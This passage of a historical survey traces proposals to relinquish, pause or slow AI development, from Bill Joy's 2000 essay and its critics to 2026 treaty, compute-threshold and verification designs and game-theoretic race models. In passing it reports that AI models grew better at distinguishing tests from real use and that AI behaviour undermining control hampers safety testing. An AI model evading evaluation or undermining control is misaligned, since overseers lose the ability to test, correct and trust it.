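# Calls to relinquish or halt AI development, from Bill Joy in 2000 to the 2023 pause letter and the slowdown proposals of 2026

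## What it means to give up or halt a technology

Since 2000, some scientists, engineers and campaigners have argued that people should not build certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), or should stop building them until someone knows how to make them safe. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early version of this argument in a magazine essay in 2000. For two decades, most technologists, and most of the researchers who worried about AI, dismissed the idea as impossible or harmful. An open letter revived it in 2023, and by 2026 it had reached protest movements, bills in the US Congress, draft treaties and the heads of the leading AI companies.

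### The terms

Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology, or not to pursue certain knowledge, because it is too dangerous. The term is Joy's, and he applied it to machines that can copy themselves, including intelligent robots. A single laboratory can relinquish something on its own. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, and it also binds people who would rather continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2023 argument that nobody should ever develop AI above certain levels of capability. A treaty based on that argument would contain no exit clause.

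A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to a defined activity. It ends on a set date or when the parties meet a condition. The 2023 letter called for a six-month moratorium on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that letter, called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Despite that word, the proposal is a moratorium with no end date, because the statement names two conditions for lifting it, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

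A slowdown, or pacing, means continuing development but deliberately more slowly. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, though they worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

Supporters of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speeding up the development of AI tools that favor defenders over hackers and help defenders patch flaws in critical infrastructure faster. Slowing dangerous technologies would mean moving money and researchers away from very large, poorly understood models.

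Writers often blur these terms. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, groups general slowdowns, shifts of effort and outright halts together, and the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats a pause as one form of pacing. The differences matter in practice because a ban has to define the activity it forbids, and a temporary rule needs a way to end.

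### What people fear, and why waiting appeals to them

Two dangers dominate the debate. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In July 2026 Casper and colleagues reported that new AI capabilities had raised the number of vulnerabilities people were finding in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

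The other danger is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that the systems they reviewed were not capable of this but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. A few months later, Casper and colleagues described AI behavior that undermines control as a major obstacle to safety testing in practice and an early warning.

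Both fears arise because nobody has a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. Part of the difficulty is that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how far the results carry over. Handing the work to AI agents may not help, since their mistakes would probably be harder for humans to spot. People might also have less time to notice a problem under recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one.

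Holding back AI delays its benefits but may prevent an error that could be irreversible and that nobody can yet check for. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so a slower developer reaches each level better prepared. But it also spends more months at each level, exposed to its risks. Delay helps only if the better preparation outweighs the longer exposure.

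Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### What a halt requires

Any halt needs a definition of what it forbids. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, studied what made earlier weapons agreements hold and found that, in wartime, states generally kept complete bans better than rules with exceptions. But AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre compare an agreement on "No AI" to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization".

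Most proposals therefore aim at frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and rely on something countable. This is usually compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) works through a test case in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other monitor it.

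A compute threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute, so Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below current levels. Developers can also add capability without a new training run by using more compute when a model answers questions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, which means restricting some research.

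The parties also need a way to detect violations. Large training runs are much easier to detect than research because they occupy buildings full of specialized chips and draw a great deal of power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and similar plans rely on controlling the supply of those chips. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready for use and others may be undesirable.

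Checking compliance can also expose secrets. The same cluster of chips may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a military program, so an inspector who confirms that a training run stayed under the threshold may learn about other work too. If a state limits access to protect those secrets, its rival has more doubt about compliance and asks for more access. Daley thinks certainty is impossible, but that inspectors should catch serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond, which means before someone has trained and copied a forbidden model.

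The number of parties matters too. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree, and they expected the wide spread of AI to make agreements on military AI difficult. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, which they expect only a few rich states with the largest data centers could attempt. Their view assumes that building such a system takes enormous resources, and they concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

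Each party must have a reason to comply, and that reason is reciprocity, the expectation that the other side will answer a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The legal form of an agreement seems to matter little. Lamberth and Scharre point to binding treaties that states broke and informal understandings that they kept.

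Finally, a temporary halt needs a condition for ending it, which proposals have worked out less fully than any other part. Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement, and found none that spelled out how the whole treaty would end once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. Finke argues that a good condition tracks the real danger, leaves no doubt about when the parties have met it, respects national sovereignty and has worked before. No candidate meets all four criteria. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it may end before the danger has passed, and developers can use the time to prepare for rapid development afterward. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may disagree with it. As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which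 a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing it. The proposal includes a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

### Why two rivals may race when both would rather stop

Reciprocity is hard to establish at the start, and a small model shows why. Gan considers two countries that each choose to pause or to advance. He assigns a value of 1 to surviving and a further 4 to strategic control, which the countries split equally unless one of them advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, and give these payoffs, with country A's first:

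| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by advancing, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused.

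Verification, meaning checks that the parties to an agreement keep it, lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose A advances in secret and B finds out in time. B then restarts its own program, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, and A also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) on average. This drops to 2.5, the value of an honest pause, once *p* reaches about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheats anyway at that level of monitoring succeeds about two times in three.

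Monitoring is also worthwhile only if it costs each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. In Gan's example, the cost rises over time because both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the paused leader sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years in. Shorter warning times require more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months its cost uses up the whole gain. Even before then, verification makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

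All of this depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. If that chance of catastrophe were 35 percent instead of 20, the 3.2 in the table would fall to 2.45, just below the value of a joint pause, and neither country would want to advance unless it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it fits superintelligence better, because a race would bring risks of war and of losing control that threaten the winner as well. Verification is easier in a trust dilemma because neither side is looking for a chance to cheat, so each only needs reassurance that the other has stopped.

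Which model fits depends largely on what governments believe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a race is the only stable outcome when two states are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than a loss of control. As the harm they expect from losing control rises, a joint pause becomes stable, and if they expect enough harm, each state would stop whatever the other did. In May 2026 they thought the room for a moratorium was still limited but growing.

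### Five recurring objections

Much the same objections have met these proposals since 2000. Grace collected many of them in 2022, and they reduce to five claims.

1. A halt cannot be enforced. Too many governments and companies would have to agree, each would gain by breaking its word, and inspectors could not catch them all. Roussel and colleagues report that most criticism of the 2025 superintelligence statement concerned feasibility, in particular the incentive for each state to defect.

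2. The technology is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, made this reply to Joy, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight in place of relinquishment. On this view a refusal changes who builds the technology and when, but not whether it arrives.

3. A halt would backfire. Careful developers would obey and careless ones would overtake them, or a democracy would stop and hand the lead to an authoritarian rival. A related worry is overhang: unused capacity, such as idle chips, builds up during a pause and lets AI jump ahead quickly when the pause ends.

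4. It comes too early to help. Researchers learn most about safety from systems close to the dangerous ones, so time bought long beforehand is mostly wasted, and regulators cannot write good rules for machines that do not exist yet.

5. It gives up too much good. Advanced AI could cure diseases, make people richer and protect humanity from other catastrophes, and some people alive today would die waiting for it.

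## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies to it, 2000–2010

The idea that people should refuse to build thinking machines is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machinery because a scholar convinced them that machines were evolving and would one day supplant humanity. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more narrowly in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do certain jobs, such as those of a judge or a psychotherapist, even if they could, because the work calls for human understanding.

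Joy also drew on a more troubling forerunner, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a long passage from Kaczynski's manifesto, which Joy had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski asked readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make the decisions, he argued, they would lose power without deliberately surrendering it. They would accept more and more machine decisions because the results were better, until society was too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people kept control instead, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in this reasoning and felt he had to confront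 it.

### Why Joy thought the new technologies were worse than the bomb

Joy was an unlikely critic of technology. He was chief scientist at Sun, had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had helped develop the Java programming language. Until 1999 he expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules were practical, and Joy concluded that progress could continue for another 30 years. He estimated that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot.

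From there, Joy thought it only a small step to a "robot species" that could make improved copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on what might follow. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do much the same to humans by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

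Joy worried about three fields, which he called GNR: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. An engineered germ or a tiny machine that copies itself can spread from a single accident, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy expected GNR to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit.

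Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was a designed plague, released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. For nanotechnology he borrowed a scenario from Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist, in which microscopic machines outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. Researchers called this the "gray goo problem".

The history of the atomic bomb convinced Joy that scientists seldom stop a project once it has momentum. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler might get the bomb first, yet it continued after Germany's defeat. When some physicists suggested stopping, the project's scientific leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for going on. In 1946 the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union exploded its own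 bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that the chance to avoid an arms race had passed very quickly. In 2000 he thought habit, profit and competition were driving a new race, with no enemy like Nazi Germany to justify it.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed colonizing space, but Joy objected that this would abandon most of humanity and that the danger might follow the colonists. Drexler proposed a shield of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere. He also thought that defenses against engineered germs and robots would come too late and would be at least as dangerous to develop as the original threats. He concluded that relinquishment, including limits on knowledge, was the only realistic alternative.

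Much of Joy's argument rests on this rejection of defenses, for which he gave little evidence. He cited the failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and the possible malfunction of a machine that nobody had built. Neither is much evidence about other defenses, such as vaccines. Most of his critics believed that defenses could keep up, which explains much of what they recommended.

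### How relinquishment would work

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, made alone and without preconditions. He explained it as self-interest. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. Treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 extended the policy to other countries. Joy hoped that such agreements, followed by the abolition of nuclear weapons, would build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

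Joy thought checking compliance would be difficult but not impossible, and that the difficulty would depend on how hard it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were relatively easy to check because civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) had no such division, so enforcement would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Joy expected companies and individuals to resist the loss of privacy, and suggested new intellectual property protections to make openness more acceptable to companies.

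Inspectors would also need help from scientists and engineers, so Joy asked them to adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at high personal cost. He took encouragement from Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction.

Joy only partly acknowledged how hard the plan would be to enforce. If knowledge alone is enough to build something catastrophic, which is what made GNR so frightening, inspectors have no large factory or rare material to look for. Joy added that people can copy ideas freely and can never take them back, so a halt has to come before the discovery. Someone would then have to know in advance which research leads to the dangerous result.

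Joy did not say which lines of AI research should stop, who would choose them or what would happen to a country that refused. He thought humanity first had to agree on what it wanted, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, long-running meetings on arms control. Critics who treated the essay as a finished policy took it to be more definite than it was, although it was also fair to criticize its vagueness.

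### Those who agreed, wholly or in part

The essay attracted attention largely because of its author. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) called it a rare cry of caution from the industry. Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers were strangely silent, or told him that experts had already written about all of it.

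The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer accepted Joy's argument about AI but not about genetics or nanotechnology. Writing in The Globe and Mail (2000), he argued that machines more intelligent than people would have no reason to remain their slaves, and that humanity could, and perhaps should, put on the brakes. But he found it unconscionable to tell a boy with leukemia that genetic research was over, and he expected nanotechnology to end poverty by letting everyone make whatever they needed. He thought these two technologies would serve human purposes, while a thinking machine might have purposes of its own. This was an early case for stopping AI alone. It avoided the most common objection to Joy, the loss of medical cures, but only by saying little about what AI might contribute to medicine.

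In *Enough* (2003), the environmentalist Bill McKibben argued that people already had enough technology and should go no further, above all in genetically engineering children. He was less worried about extinction than about what would become of human life if engineers could redesign it. His position does not depend on any estimate of catastrophe, so better safety measures would not answer it. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), Kurzweil quoted McKibben's comparison of technology to beer, in which one is good, two may be better and eight are almost certainly a mistake. He replied that the comparison ignored how much suffering further progress could relieve.

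### The main critics and their conclusions

Four sets of replies contain most of the case against Joy. Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in 1998 had prompted the essay, answered it in October 2000 and returned to the subject for several years. The philosopher Max More had already replied in May, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). His institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits, including aging. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote a short response within weeks of Joy's essay and a longer one the next year. McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, wrote about AI specifically in *Accelerating AI*.

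Some of Joy's critics said a halt was impossible, others said it was undesirable, and several moved from one claim to the other without saying so.

| Critic | Could a halt work? | Would it be desirable? | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Not for broad fields, short of a totalitarian state | No, because it would cost cures and weaken defenses | Give up only specific dangerous designs |
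| More | No | No, even if it improved the odds of survival | Develop faster in open societies |
| Brown and Duguid | Society can slow a technology and often has | Caution can help, but exaggerated fear does harm | Build new institutions |
| McGinnis | Not with the technology and politics of 2010 | No, because it would weaken the United States and forgo AI's benefits | Fund AI designed to be safe |

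### The case that a halt could not work

Kurzweil shared Joy's view of the dangers and often defended it against people who thought such machines were impossible, but he objected to relinquishment. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a general trend toward smaller technology rather than of any single program. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. Hundreds of separate projects were contributing, mostly in small and harmless steps. He argued that a government could not stop the field without stopping nearly all technology, which would require totalitarian rule.

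Kurzweil supported the point by quoting Kaczynski, whom Joy had quoted for the opposite purpose. Kaczynski had argued that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad, because medicine, for instance, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers could not be separated, but thought the benefits were worth the dangers.

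He also argued that if responsible researchers gave up a broad field, the work would continue underground, where terrorists and other reckless people would have a monopoly on the expertise. This fits poorly with his account of why technology advances. If progress comes from hundreds of projects building on one another in a competitive economy, people working in secret would lose most of what makes it fast. A ban might leave the remaining work in worse hands, as he feared, but would probably slow it considerably.

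Kurzweil described Joy's proposal as the wholesale abandonment of certain fields. Joy's wording was narrower in places. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" and of distinguishing relinquished activities from legitimate ones, which implies that some work in each field would continue. But he also proposed limits on knowledge without saying where they would be, so Kurzweil had some reason to read the proposal broadly.

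More argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that could bring them great wealth, better health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he thought they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called the proposal a utopian fantasy that would turn into a dystopia as soon as someone tried to enforce it.

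Max More accused Joy of assuming that humanity could agree, but Joy had written "if we could agree" and warned of an arms race otherwise. Still, More was right that the essay never explained how people who disagreed would come to agree. Joy's best answer was his example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for other countries. More considered any such step in genetics, nanotechnology or robotics to be unilateral disarmament.

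By 2010 the discussion had moved closer to AI. McGinnis pointed out that relinquishment would require legal prohibitions. He thought no nation was likely to stop alone, since computing power had become central to defense. A global agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, which Iran and North Korea had demonstrated. He expected it to be much harder to verify, because a nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, while researchers could pursue AI by many routes "in a garage", or at least with no more money than a college has. For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

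He was especially critical of the scientists' oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would prevent others from honoring it, and private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even sincere scientists would have trouble complying, because nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually advance AI. This last objection is the most serious because it applies to any halt that must come before a discovery.

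McGinnis called the oath Joy's principal idea for enforcement, which is not quite fair. Joy presented it as a support for inspections, and the weaknesses of an oath alone do not show that inspections would fail. The argument about garages does apply to inspections, and Joy had no answer to it. But McGinnis limited his claim to "current technology and current geopolitics", a qualification that Kurzweil and More did not make. If advanced AI turned out to need scarce and conspicuous equipment, then by his own reasoning a ban would be easier to verify.

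### The case that a halt would do harm

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that research on bioengineered treatments was over because someone might misuse it. He reminded Congress that human life expectancy had been 37 years in 1800. Max More went further and called aging and death a "serial extinction" that people had learned to accept. Joy never denied these benefits, but he thought near immortality was not worth a serious risk of extinction, and that people could find other goals than endless growth. The two sides disagreed partly about how to weigh the benefits against the risk and partly about how large the risk was.

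More analyzed this trade-off explicitly. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it costs little and might avert an infinite loss. In the same way, relinquishment makes sense if

reduction in the chance of extinction × loss from extinction > cost of relinquishing.

Max More accepted the form of Joy's argument but disputed its estimates. He put the chance of a successful global halt at practically zero, and argued that a partial halt would increase the danger because responsible people would disarm while hateful or authoritarian people would not. He also argued that, under a halt, billions of people would continue to fall ill and die.

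He also argued that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the free pursuit of knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above survival. Evidence that a halt could work would therefore probably not have changed his mind. Among the replies, this is the clearest statement that a halt would be wrong even if it were possible. It is also the hardest to defend to people who do not share those values, since they would bear the risk too.

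Kurzweil and Joy also disagreed on a more practical question, whether a halt would weaken defenses. Kurzweil argued that programmers had kept computer viruses under control because knowledge about them was widely available. He estimated the damage from viruses at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks, and expected society to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, while a physical replicator could do substantial damage in the world. Improving a defense after each attack works for computer viruses because people survive the attacks, but it would not help against something that could end civilization the first time.

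This disagreement depends on who gains most from a responsible country's research. If rivals mainly copy it, the country makes itself safer by stopping, as Joy thought the United States had done with biological weapons, but stopping leaves the country exposed if its own defenders are the main users, as More and Kurzweil believed. The answer may well differ between a germ, a microscopic machine and an AI system, but the replies of 2000 mostly treated GNR as one thing.

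McGinnis based his version on American power. He thought the United States supplied peace and security to the rest of the world, so if it gave up AI, everyone would lose and hostile states would have more reason to develop it. He also expected robots to make war less destructive, because an army with no soldiers of its own to protect could use less lethal force. And he thought AI could help governments understand other fast-moving technologies and warn of their dangers, so a ban on AI would make it harder to manage the risks Joy had described in genetics and nanotechnology.

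The argument about totalitarianism shows how easily the two kinds of objection merged. In his 2004 statement, Kurzweil wrote that stopping GNR was not feasible, at least without a totalitarian system. Taken literally, this means a halt is possible but would require an unacceptable political system. A less intrusive method of enforcement would answer that objection, but no method would help if a halt were truly impossible. Joy had anticipated some loss of privacy and freedom, but he never estimated how much.

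### The brakes society already has

Brown and Duguid (2000) disagreed with Joy for almost the opposite reason. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they accused him of looking at technology in isolation and therefore seeing no way to control it. They argued that governments, courts, markets and protest movements shape technologies as much as technologies shape society, and that forecasters who forget this tend to be wrong, whether hopeful or afraid.

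Nuclear power was the main example in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). Brown and Duguid recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that every household would have its own supply of uranium, and experts who expected in 1974 that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country had about 100. Technical problems, high costs, protests and regulation had slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops.

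This is evidence against Joy's claim that humanity had "no brakes", but it also counts against Kurzweil. If protesters, regulators and consumers could hold back two profitable technologies in democratic countries, slowing a whole field does not require a totalitarian state. Brown and Duguid wrote that delay and hesitation are not necessarily bad when speed is part of the problem. However, their examples concern slowdowns, and Joy feared technologies for which a single release might be enough to cause disaster. Having 100 nuclear plants instead of 4,000 makes most people safer, but having fewer laboratories that could release an unstoppable replicator may only postpone the disaster.

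Brown and Duguid had a separate answer to that fear. They argued that nothing replicates on its own, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. A virus that spreads too efficiently kills its hosts and dies out, and early artificial replicators would survive only in carefully controlled conditions. Society could therefore contain them by controlling their environment, as it had limited disease through sanitation. This is a good reply to gray goo but is less convincing for AI software, whose environment is the computers people have already installed around the world. Brown and Duguid noted that users can always disconnect or shut down, but the passage that first alarmed Joy had described people too dependent on machines to turn them off.

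They also thought intelligent robots were a distant prospect. They wrote that computers could not learn in any significant way and were almost as far as ever from the common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 at which experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Later AI systems could learn in significant ways, which undercut one of their main reasons for not being alarmed.

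Lastly, Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerated warnings do harm. In the eighteenth century, the economist Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, and his forecast helped to justify Britain's harsh nineteenth-century Poor Laws. A society frightened of its technology might similarly give up civil liberties. They wanted new institutions, like the agencies governments created for nuclear power, and found Joy's appeal to individual conscience weak in comparison. They overlooked how much of his plan also relied on treaties and inspections. They still credited him with raising the alarm and hoped it would make society act in time to prove him wrong.

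### Fine-grained relinquishment and friendly AI

Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much of a field to give up. He supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organization, that nanotechnologists should not develop machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so operators could stop it from multiplying by withholding them.

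Such a rule is easier to accept than a halt to a whole field because it sacrifices few benefits. It may also be easier to define, since an inspector can ask whether a design contains its own copying instructions, but someone still has to enforce it. Max More welcomed these measures as protection against accidents among people willing to follow them, but expected less careful developers to refuse. Kurzweil wanted regulators to oversee the rules and police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and he mentioned that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for key words. He had warned that broad relinquishment would lead to totalitarianism, but his own alternative also involved considerable monitoring.

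The larger gap in Kurzweil's proposal concerned AI. By 2004 he was calling unfriendly AI the most daunting of the three dangers, because he considered intelligence the most powerful force in the universe. Yet his examples of fine-grained relinquishment all concerned physical replicators. He named no AI design that researchers should give up, and no safeguard, comparable to the central server for replicators, that would let people keep control of a machine more intelligent than themselves. He also admitted that each layer of protection would work only up to a certain level of sophistication.

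McGinnis tried to fill this gap with friendly AI, meaning AI with humanlike abilities that would not decide on its own to harm people. He took the idea from the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization, which also thought relinquishment infeasible. McGinnis argued that people often feared AI because they imagined it would share the human desire for power, which evolution gave people but machines need not have. He saw indifference as the greater danger, since a machine might harm people while solving some unrelated problem. He thought programmers could prevent this fairly easily by making the system weigh human values.

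His policy was more cautious than that confidence suggests. He conceded that the government could not define friendly AI clearly enough to regulate it or offer a prize for it. He therefore proposed research grants, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that would advance AI and include safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it worked. He hoped that friendly AI, once it existed, would help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other kinds of AI.

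For that to happen, friendly AI would have to stay ahead, and McGinnis wrote that this would require a continued lead in computing power. This is hard to reconcile with his main reason for thinking a ban unverifiable, which is that someone could build advanced AI in a garage. If that is possible, a government program cannot count on building it first or staying ahead. But if computing power decides who leads, people working in garages are unlikely to build it, and that reason is much weaker.

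## Why early AI risk researchers chose to steer AI instead of stopping it, 2001–2014

McGinnis took the idea of friendly AI from people who feared AI far more than he did. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described design features meant to produce a benevolent machine. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the sudden leap in ability that recursive self-improvement might produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was giving similar warnings at Oxford. For more than a decade, almost none of these people called for a halt, though they had the strongest reasons to want one.

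### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 percent. One possible cause was a badly programmed superintelligence. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who had asked.

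Bostrom nevertheless thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories, because the world had many independent powers and limited surveillance. He accepted that an imperfect ban is sometimes enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where a little cheating does limited harm. But with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal.

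Nick Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps over their order, than over whether they arrived at all. He therefore proposed differential technological development. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defenses before many independent powers had the means to attack.

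Bostrom originated the idea of differential technological development, and in 2002 the same reasoning led him to favor speeding up work on superintelligence. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers by advising on policy and shortening the period between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defense. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

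That conclusion depends on the superintelligence working as intended, since a badly programmed one would protect nobody. The case for building superintelligence early to deal with other dangers weakens as AI's share of the total danger grows.

Bostrom also had a reason to reject a permanent ban even if it worked. He counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never developed advanced technology, because it would have lost most of its potential. He called this outcome a "crunch", and one of his examples was a world government run by a religious or ecological movement that stopped progress for good. McKibben, who thought people already had enough technology, would not have considered such a stop a disaster. But Bostrom's objection applies only to a permanent stop, not to a long delay.

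### The completion conjecture and its "if"

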